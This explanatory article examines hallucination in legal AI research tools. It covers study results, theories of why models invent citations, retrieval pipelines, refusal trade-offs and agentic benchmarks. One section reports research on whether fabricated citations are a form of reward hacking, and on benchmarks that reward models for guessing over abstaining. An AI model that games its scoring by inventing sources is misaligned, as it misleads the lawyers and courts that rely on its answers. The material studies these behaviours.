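The rates in the last column of this table shouldn't be used to rank the tools, because they count different kinds of error. In mid-2024, 1.23% of GPT-4o's citations were false, meaning that no case existed under the name given. In the same period, 33% of answers from Westlaw's research tool contained a hallucination, which could be a false statement of any kind. Ranking the two by these rates would misleadingly make GPT-4o look about 27 times as reliable as Westlaw's tool.

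GPT-4o's error rate also depended on the test. Its false-citation rate was 1.23% in one study, while in another, a version released a few months later misdescribed the law in 43% of responses about Los Angeles. The second study asked the model to find the right section of a statute and summarise it accurately, which is much harder than naming a real case, so the higher rate doesn't mean the model had become 35 times worse.

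The researchers also chose their questions for different purposes. Magesh and colleagues wanted hard research problems, Vals AI wanted typical work from private practice, and Liu and colleagues started from filings in which AI had already made errors. A tool's results could change a lot from one set of questions to another. Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, so Lexis+ AI's lead over Westlaw in spring 2024 means more than any comparison between rows.

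None of these six studies tested CoCounsel Legal or Lexis+ with Protégé, the flagship research products of Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis in December 2026. The figures for their predecessors are more than two and a half years old. Newer products increasingly work as agents, which carry out a series of searches and other steps before writing an answer. They can make errors during these steps, for instance by recalling an earlier finding incorrectly. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark released in September, classifies these errors separately from misstatements of the law, on the ground that earlier legal benchmarks tested only single answers.

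## Why do language models invent legal authorities, and could they stop?

In its first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Legal citations in those documents repeat a strict pattern, which the model learns to reproduce almost perfectly.

Citation details are hard for a model to get right because they are arbitrary. The name *J.D. v. Azar* doesn't indicate that the decision is in volume 925 of its reporter, so a model answering from memory gets the volume right only if it has retained that fact. If it hasn't, a number is still the most likely next piece of text, so the model writes one, and the citation looks as plausible as a correct one.

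### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model trained this way must produce falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days that a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that nobody can work out one fact from the others, and that the model writes without a prompt.

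The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, about 20% of the next facts from the same source will be new. The facts already seen therefore account for only about 80% of what the source produces, so a calibrated model can give them only about 80% of its probability. It has to spread the other 20% over statements that were not in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

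In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They derived it from a more general link between generating statements and classifying them. Suppose someone uses a model's probabilities to sort valid statements from random errors in an equal mix of the two. The model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice the error rate of this sorting. If the sorting is no better than a coin toss, nearly everything the model generates is false.

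For arbitrary facts, their bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays, *E* is 364. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and *δ* is zero, the model must give a false birthday in at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, of its responses.

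Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) tested the relationship by training models on synthetic biographies and varying how often each fact appeared. Two 2026 papers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues) and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, describe those results as largely corroborating the theory.

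The theorem suggests that models should have the most trouble with obscure decisions. A famous Supreme Court case appears in many later opinions, textbooks and news articles. The judge and docket number of an obscure decision such as *Luther v. Locke*, from the Wilgarten example, may appear in the training data once or not at all, especially because developers try to remove duplicates. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that the models tested by Dahl and colleagues hallucinated least about Supreme Court cases and most about the basic details of district court cases, which fits this prediction.

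However, the theorem doesn't explain every false citation. Kalai and Vempala doubted that it covers references to books and articles, because authors publicise their work and most references appear in several places. Models still invent such references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how a neural network stores information, since it stores titles less reliably than a database does. This explanation better fits one of the errors in *Mata*, where ChatGPT gave the wrong citation for the Supreme Court's *Zicherman* decision even though the correct one probably appeared many times in its training data.

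### Why later training leaves the guesses in

The theorem applies to models that have only been through pretraining. Developers then put a model through post-training, in which it learns from example answers and from rewards for good ones. In principle, they could use this stage to teach it to say "I don't know" instead of guessing at a citation.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage developers to build models that guess rather than abstain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that response lower than a fair answer containing factual errors. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model maximises its score by always guessing.

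Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the test designer sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

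For *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. At 95% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer. The expected score falls to zero at 90% confidence and −1 at 80%.

Even 90% confidence is a low standard for a court filing. If a brief has ten citations, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. Raising that chance to about 90% would take 99% confidence in each citation, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer.

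The penalty can change which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns below show the same results scored with different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −670.6 |
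| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −171.2 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores much higher with any of the penalties shown.

Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy (from 49% to 42% for GPT-5), so a developer trying to top a leaderboard would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score.

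The same experiment suggests that stating the rule isn't enough. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The threshold also works only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a model with retrieval whose confidence differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average. The model gave many wrong answers with confidence above 80%, and sometimes declined questions it usually got right. Researchers are now trying to fix this through training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for being right and for stating its confidence accurately, so that a user can discard answers below a chosen confidence level. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit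 Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow whatever confidence target the user states, because training with one fixed penalty teaches only one threshold.

Kalai and two of his three co-authors were at OpenAI when they published the 2025 paper, which attributes much of the problem to public leaderboards. But developers decide which scores to optimise, so a company that sells a legal tool could penalise false citations in its own training and testing without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

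### Does the incentive to guess really explain fake citations?

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests part of this explanation. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing badly at what the measure is supposed to track, for example by citing many sources that don't exist. Naboulsi asked twelve models 900 questions, a third of them on US federal case law and the rest on academic and medical literature. The twelve were versions of three open-weight models, which anyone can download, saved after pretraining and after each of three later training stages.

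Asking post-trained models for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it to about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. In models with pretraining alone, the citation request lowered the share from 9% to under 1%, but these models seldom cited anything. The increase was about as large for case law as for the other two fields.

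The exact rates are uncertain because an AI judge checked most of the citations. In a sample of 150 that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking process caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. The scoring method that Naboulsi registered before the experiment gave a smaller rise, from 32% to 57%. Both methods still show a large effect, which lawyers can trigger by asking for more cases.

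The experiment provides less support for the idea that rewards cause the fabrication. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure but real works, where the models were unlikely to remember the source and a confident guess would gain the most reward. The increase was no greater on those questions than on others.

Most of the increase also appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, when a model imitates example answers and is not yet rewarded for its own. The models may have learned from the examples that good answers contain citations. This doesn't rule out the incentive explanation, because developers can also use test scores to choose the example answers. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. The largest model in the study had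 72 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a model never chooses whether to answer, because it only computes the next piece of text. On this view, rewards change only the style of what it generates.

This objection is right that nothing in the process consults a record of real cases. But "I don't know" is also text, and training can make a model more or less likely to produce it. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8% of the subjects in the test, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained more often.

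The statistical and incentive explanations are compatible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines them. It argues that gaps in the data and limits on computation guarantee some hallucination, and that grading adds to it.

### False premises and one-sided requests

Pretraining also helps explain why models accept false premises. A model continues a text in the way its training data make likely, and documents rarely contradict their own opening. Kalai and Vempala give the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion, and note that a model is unlikely to continue with "actually never mind, I have no idea". Likewise, the text after a question about why a judge dissented usually gives reasons, and much less often corrects the premise.

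Post-training can make this worse. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research showing that raters prefer answers that agree with them. A model can therefore earn a better rating by going along with a mistake than by correcting it. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings reduces some hallucinations, including common misconceptions, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its effect on hallucination as still debated.

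The latter also discusses the opposite tendency, in which models rely on their training data instead of the premise in the prompt. This could help a model reject a false statement about a famous case, but it would help little with an invented judge, about whom the data contains nothing. It could also cause mistakes. If a lawyer tells a model that a court has just overruled a well-known decision, the model might still apply the old rule, because far more of its training data supports it.

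Asking a model to argue one side works much like asking a question with a false premise, because the request assumes that supporting authority exists. Briefs in the training data normally follow a proposition with a case that supports it. If no such case exists, the only valid response is to decline or correct the request, and any supporting citation the model generates is false. Schwartz's requests to ChatGPT in *Mata* were one-sided in this way. ChatGPT could have answered a neutral question with "no" and cited real cases.

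Evidence from actual products is mixed. LLRX describes research by Anna Guo in which most of the tools tested accepted the false premise in leading questions about contract obligations that did not exist. But the legal products that Magesh and colleagues tested performed better on questions with false premises than on ordinary research questions. Retrieval may help here, because a search that finds nothing relevant can indicate that the premise is false.

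### Could a model avoid hallucination altogether?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a computer program that always produces an output, and truth as a rule that gives every possible question exactly one correct output. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, it gives an incorrect output for at least one question.

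Their proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. Suppose there are three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model B | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| The truth | No | Yes | No |

The last row reverses the bold answers, so Model A is wrong on question 1, Model B on question 2 and Model C on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models and questions, with a separate row for each model at each stage of its training. A variation makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

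The proof shows that for any set of models that a program can list, there is some possible set of correct answers on which every model makes errors. It doesn't show that American law is such a set, and it gives no hallucination rate. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make errors in practice. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth would then fail about once in a million uses. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for the conclusion in its title.

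Xu and colleagues also identify tasks on which models must fail because the computation takes too long, such as listing every possible string of a given length. Finding a case by its citation takes far less computation. They acknowledge that their results don't explain hallucinations on problems that a model has enough computing power to solve. Most invented cases would be hallucinations of this kind.

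In reply, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning those with pretraining alone. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know." Under their own bound, a system that makes no errors can't be calibrated in their sense, but a finished product doesn't have to match the statistics of its training data. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain, though accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

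The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" counts as a failure whenever the correct output is something else. But they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. They also say their main theorem doesn't apply when a model can draw on outside knowledge, such as a database.

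Neither proof rules out a hallucination rate of zero for a legal research tool that is allowed to refuse questions. But a tool could reach zero by refusing everything, so neither proof shows that such a tool would be useful. *KGHaluBench* reports that GPT-5-Mini declined about half the questions in its tests. The proofs don't establish how much a lawyer would lose in practice through refusals.

### What looking a case up can settle

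Fabrication is the easiest kind of hallucination to rule out, because looking up the source settles whether a case exists, independently of the model. The same lookup shows whether a quotation and page number are correct. A tool can avoid inventing cases if it takes every citation directly from a database of decisions and never lets the model generate one itself.

If a database is incomplete, a failed search is weak evidence that an authority doesn't exist. Naboulsi left state courts out of the experiment because CourtListener lacks some of their unreported decisions. Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model can search, tests with no penalty for errors still reward a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

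When the law changes, looking up the current law solves only part of the problem. LLRX describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model took a law school exam in administrative law and applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. An up-to-date database would have shown the overruling, but it could not have settled what happens to every older decision that relied on *Chevron*, which later courts have to work out case by case.

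Contested legal questions are even harder. Suppose two federal appeals courts have read a statute differently and the Supreme Court has not ruled. A lawyer in a circuit that has not decided the question can look up both decisions, but cannot look up which reading will prevail there. A good answer has to describe the disagreement, and a tool that presents either reading as settled law misleads the lawyer even if every citation is real.

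The theories above explain little about such errors because they assume that the truth is already fixed. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each question. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the framework of Kalai and Vempala counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents can produce it. A model that repeats an overruled rule from an old opinion therefore doesn't hallucinate under that definition, although it gives the lawyer bad law. A confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem either. A model could be 99% sure that both appeals court decisions exist, and be right, but still have no correct answer to give about which one the third circuit will follow.

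## How far do retrieval and refusing to answer reduce the errors?

Models answer legal questions much better when they can look up the law. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models 413 difficult questions on American law. The best model answered 42.9% of them fully correctly with search tools and 8.7% without. Retrieval is best at preventing invented cases and helps less when a system finds the wrong case or misreads the right one. A tool can avoid some of those errors by refusing more questions, but that makes it less useful.

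### One question, step by step

When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI in spring 2024, it presented an overruled California decision as good law. In that decision, *Arturo D.*, the state's supreme court allowed police to make limited searches of a car without a warrant when the driver had no identification to show. The court later overruled it in *People v. Lopez*, which Lexis+ AI cited as support for the *Arturo D.* rule.

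Vendors publish few details of their systems, so nobody outside LexisNexis can say exactly where that answer went wrong. But retrieval systems tend to follow similar steps, and the error could have occurred at several of them.

A system may start by rewriting the question. The lawyer might type "no ID", while court opinions use terms like "warrantless searches" and "identification documents", so adding those terms makes the right cases easier to find. Rewriting can also bring out the underlying legal issue. Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a plane crash. The tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was about negligence, and they think it searched without first working out the issue. But rewriting can introduce errors. For example, if the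 new version of the car question leaves out "California", the search may return sound law from the wrong state.

The system then searches its database. A keyword method such as BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. An embedding search converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds passages with similar numbers. It can match "car" with "vehicle", but it can also match texts that are close in meaning and legally unrelated. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in prosecutions for morally wrongful acts. The tool relied on a source defining moral turpitude, a different legal concept. Similar wording may also explain why it offered *Luther v. Locke* as an opinion by the fictional Judge Luther Wilgarten. The plaintiff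 was William Luther, and the short opinion uses the word "judge" nine times.

Neither BM25 nor embedding search is always better. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) searched Canadian court decisions for answers to 532 questions. On average, BM25 put 19% of the relevant decisions in its top ten results, compared with 46% for the best embedding system. These figures are uncertain because legal experts who checked results from four of the embedding systems found that some decisions marked as irrelevant were relevant. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) got the opposite result on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The passages BM25 retrieved covered 82% to 86% of the points in the reference answers, compared with about 65% for an embedding search.

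The difference may come from how the questions were worded. The Canadian questions are written the way lawyers and members of the public would describe a problem. GPT-4 generated the GDPR questions from the text of the law, so they probably share more words with it, which favours keyword search.

Next, the system ranks the results and keeps the best few. The ranking can favour the right jurisdiction, higher courts and recent decisions. For the car question, it should put *Lopez* above *Arturo D.* and the older cases that followed that decision. Text alone provides little basis for that order, because all of these cases discuss similar facts in similar words. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, someone wants to stop a former partner from repeatedly entering the house, and two systems returned a case in which police had entered a murder suspect's home.

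Systems usually retrieve passages instead of whole decisions, and where a passage starts and ends can matter. If a passage from *Lopez* included the court's description of the old rule but ended before the court rejected it, Lexis+ AI could easily have produced the answer it gave. This explanation is a guess, because the tool showed users which documents it had retrieved but not which parts the model received. Zhao and colleagues found that larger passages generally worked better, though not for every system.

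The model then writes its answer from the passages. It can copy a case's name and citation instead of generating them from memory, which removes the main cause of invented cases. But it still has to distinguish what a court decided from what the court described. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in things they created in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, which owned the game. In another answer, the tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

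After that, the system links its citations to documents. If it accepts only citations that match something in its database, it can't cite an invented case. This safeguard may have been incomplete in 2024, because Magesh and colleagues cite a report from that year of Lexis+ AI citing cases dated 2025. Even a working link doesn't show that the document supports the sentence. For example, the link to *Lopez* leads to a real decision that contradicts the answer.

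Finally, the system can run its citations through a citator. This would show that the court had overruled *Arturo D.*, but it would not flag *Lopez*, because *Lopez* is still good law.

A citator can even make an error harder to notice. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool wrote its statements first, then added citations and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag, which marks a decision that is no longer good law on at least one point. One answer stated an exception to a rule about courts of equity without a citation. The wording came from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point, but because the case wasn't cited, the user didn't see its red flag.

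Newer products can also attach false content to real sources. In *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court faulted a lawyer in 2026 for false quotations from real cases. According to LLRX, the lawyer had filed a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. A single case can't show how often this happens.

### What caused the errors in the 2024 products

Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved to judge what contributed to the error. "Inapplicable authority" means a source that comes from the wrong court or jurisdiction, concerns the wrong statute, or has since been overruled.

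| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers. They add up to more than 100% because an answer can have several causes.

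Poor retrieval contributed to hallucinations in about 8% of all Lexis+ AI answers and 7% of all Westlaw answers, so the two tools' searches failed about equally often. It contributed to a much smaller share of Westlaw's hallucinations because Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often. Faulty reasoning contributed to hallucinations in about 5% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 20% of Westlaw's, so nearly all of the gap between their hallucination rates came from what the models did with the documents. Westlaw's longer answers also gave its model more chances to make a mistake.

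The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the benefit of better search. If perfect retrieval had prevented every hallucination that poor retrieval contributed to, Lexis+ AI's rate would have fallen from 17% to 9%, and Westlaw's from 33% to 26%. The real benefit could be smaller, because some of those hallucinations also had other causes. The researchers inferred the causes without seeing inside the systems, so small differences in the table mean little.

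The tools seldom accepted a false premise in a user's question. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for a case showing that negligent government action can violate the right to due process, it replied that intentional interference can violate the right but negligence cannot, and cited cases for both points. Ask Practical Law AI rarely hallucinated on such questions, but mainly because it refused to answer most of them.

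### Eight retrieval systems on European law

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models. The search methods were BM25 and E5, an embedding search. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4 and two older open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. For each question, the model wrote an answer from ten passages found by the search.

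The main set had 317 questions, 149 on the GDPR in English and 168 on Luxembourg's civil code in French. A legal expert validated them all. An outside expert then wrote 142 more, half on each law, and the researchers reported results on these for six of the systems. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

| Search and model | GDPR, main set | Civil code, main set | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
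|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| BM25 with GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| BM25 with Mixtral | 20.1% | 41.1% | not reported | not reported |
| BM25 with Llama | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| E5 with GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| E5 with Mixtral | 21.5% | 13.7% | not reported | not reported |
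| E5 with Llama | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

Das and colleagues consider BM25 with GPT-5 the best system overall. On the main set of questions, it had the lowest rate of answers with unsupported claims for the civil code and tied for the lowest for the GDPR, while the worst systems had such claims in nearly half their answers. Llama generally did badly on both the main set and the expert's questions, which fits the paper's statement that the expert's questions confirmed the main trends. But BM25 with GPT-5 lost its lead on the expert's questions, where its rate for the civil code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%. E5 with GPT-4 did well on all four tests. A law firm that chose a system based on the main set alone could easily have picked the wrong one.

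GPT-5's difficulty is partly due to the length of its answers. With BM25, only 1.5% of its claims about the GDPR were unsupported on the main set, but it made nearly 18 claims per answer. GPT-4 with E5 had twice that error rate per claim, but it made only about seven claims per answer and had the same share of flawed answers.

The comparison between models on the civil code also has a problem. In the companion benchmark paper, the passages BM25 found covered about 65% of the points in the reference answers when Llama or Mixtral wrote the answer, and about 90% when GPT-4 or GPT-5 did. BM25 should find the same passages whichever model writes the answer, so the runs apparently differed in some way. The very high rates for BM25 with Llama and Mixtral may therefore partly reflect worse source material.

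All of these rates measure how often models go beyond their sources, so they leave out the important case where a model gets the law wrong by repeating a source. Under the companion paper's definition, a claim is hallucinated only if it is in neither the reference answer nor any of the retrieved passages. A system that retrieved an overruled rule and repeated it faithfully would not count as hallucinating, and the *Arturo D.* answer might not either.

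Das and colleagues also report "strict" rates that count only claims the sources contradict. Some of these are higher than the broader rates that should include them, so the strict rates are not reliable. In the companion paper's test on GDPR answers, only 2.6% of the claims the checking software flagged as contradictions really were contradictions.

False premises were harder for these systems than for the commercial products in the 2024 study. One such question asks how companies must submit their assessments to a public registry under the GDPR, which has no such requirement. The main set has only 13 false-premise questions, too few to tell much. The expert's questions about the GDPR include 26, and all six systems did worse on them than on general research questions. The rate for BM25 with GPT-5 was 30.8%, against 15.6% on general questions. On the civil code, the systems with GPT-5 and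 Llama again did worse on false premises, while those with GPT-4 did slightly better.

One possible reason is that these systems always retrieve ten passages, even when the matches are poor, so the model never gets an empty result that would suggest the premise may be false. The grading also differed, because Magesh and colleagues counted some refusals as correct answers to false-premise questions.

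### The price of refusing

A tool can reduce its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's tool in spring 2024, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of questions, largely because it could not search cases or statutes.

The table below compares the two products with two hypothetical versions of Westlaw's tool. One refuses, at random, half of the questions it would have answered directly. The other can often detect a false answer before giving it, and refuses two thirds of the questions it would have answered falsely and a tenth of those it would have answered accurately.

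| Tool, per 100 questions | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's tool, as tested | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44% |
| Westlaw's tool with a coin toss | 21 | 62.5 | 16.5 | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI, as tested | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46% |
| Westlaw's tool with selective refusal | 38 | 51 | 11 | 22% |

Deciding by coin toss whether to answer each question halves the hallucination rate without making any answer more trustworthy. The results are almost identical to those of Ask Practical Law AI. Selective refusal lowers the rate further and loses only four accurate answers.

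Whether it is better for a tool to refuse more questions depends on how much harm a false answer does. If each hallucination carries a penalty of *L* points, as in the scoring rule described earlier, Westlaw's tool scores 42 − 33*L* over 100 questions and Ask Practical Law AI scores 20 − 17*L*. Ask Practical Law AI does better only if *L* is above about 1.4, but both scores are then negative and a lawyer would be better off using neither. Lexis+ AI scores 65 − 17*L*, which stays positive until *L* reaches about 3.8. These scores assume that nobody catches the errors. A lawyer who checks every answer loses time to a hallucination but may avoid the rest of the harm.

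Citation scores have the same weakness. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI systems on Chinese legal research reports. They scored each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim, then multiplied the three scores. Under these rules, a report with no citations would get a perfect trust score. Alibaba's legal product Farui had the most trustworthy citations, averaging 0.91 out of 1, but it scored only 0.40 for covering the required issues and 0.03 for supplying legal evidence.

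To refuse selectively, a system has to recognise when its sources don't answer the question. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains for this with pairs of better and worse answers. One question asks whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and the retrieved passage says that the court "may" excuse a juror who cannot be impartial. The better answer is that the passage doesn't require the judge to excuse the juror, and refusing to answer would be a mistake. The paper also uses versions of questions with the relevant passages removed, where refusing is better than even a fluent answer.

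Most legal tests don't measure the ability to decline to answer, because the right answer is always among the options. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests what models do when the right authority is missing. It adapts CaseHOLD, a test in which a model chooses which of five holdings belongs to a cited case. A wrong guess in the adapted test is equivalent to citing a case for something it didn't decide.

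Some evidence suggests that better reasoning doesn't improve models' judgment about when to refuse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining by 24% on average. In another study it cites, when the user had left out something the task needed, models filled in the missing details and carried on in 41.1% of cases. In the car example, a model might assume that the driver had agreed to the search. A clarifying question would often be more useful than a refusal or a guess. Neither study tested legal research products, and both predate the current models.

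### Deep research

Many newer products offer "deep research", in which an AI agent plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a long report. *LawCompass* (2026) describes a typical design. One agent breaks the question into smaller tasks, a second searches statutes, cases, the web and the user's own documents for each task, and a third writes the report. If the planning fails, the system uses three standard tasks: compiling the legal authorities, finding relevant cases and analysing practical risks.

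Repeated searching could have prevented the *Arturo D.* error. After finding the case, an agent could have looked for later decisions that discuss it, found *Lopez*, and read enough to see that the court had changed the rule.

*Legal Research Bench*, which Vals AI published in October 2026, is the best independent test of this approach on American law so far. Practising lawyers wrote the questions, the reference answers and a checklist of requirements for each question, averaging about nine. The models could search the web and CourtListener, open pages, and store documents to consult later. An answer passed only if it met every requirement and all its cited links were valid.

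| Model | Fully correct with tools | Fully correct without tools | Share of available points with tools | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 85.4% | 28.7 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% | 83.4% | 66.8 | $7.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 7.3% | 85.6% | 52.1 | $2.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 2.9% | 75.3% | 112.3 | $1.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 2.2% | 68.0% | 94.4 | $1.90 |

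These are five of the thirteen models. The differences between the top three are small enough to be chance.

Every model did better with the tools, and the weakest model with them beat the strongest without them. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which requires answers to cite specific authorities, and this is harder without a way to look them up. But the tools also raised Opus 4.8's share of the available points from 63% to 85.4%, so the benefit goes beyond meeting the strict pass mark.

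Opus 4.8 failed on 57% of questions in this test, but not every failure was necessarily a hallucination, because an answer could fail just by leaving out one required statute. Many of the failures were serious, though. Across all models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most important requirements, such as the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met every requirement but had a citation that was invalid or didn't lead to the claimed authority.

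Models that searched more did not do better. Kimi K2.6 made about four times as many tool calls as Opus 4.8 and was fully correct about a third as often. In one sample question, a Virginia trucking company wants to stop paying for leased refrigerated trailers that have broken down. Kimi made 174 tool calls and met every requirement on the checklist but failed because it cited no authority. Opus made 38 calls and cited eight valid authorities but missed one requirement. The five models that got full marks each made 37 to 45 calls.

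The models were particularly weak at reconciling conflicting authorities. Averaged over all the models, 20.4% of answers to questions that required this were fully correct, compared with 29.9% for other questions. On questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law, the figure was 28.7%, slightly above the overall average of 27.2%. This is encouraging, because outdated law caused some of the worst errors in the 2024 products, and these models had no commercial citator.

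Drozdov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. In a trial with 341 checklist items, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers 87.4% of the time and was slightly stricter than they were. No lawyers answered the questions themselves, so it isn't clear how many a competent researcher would get fully right. The test covers general models that were all given the same tools, not finished products. Lexis+ with Protégé and CoCounsel Legal have larger databases and their own citators, and could do better or worse.

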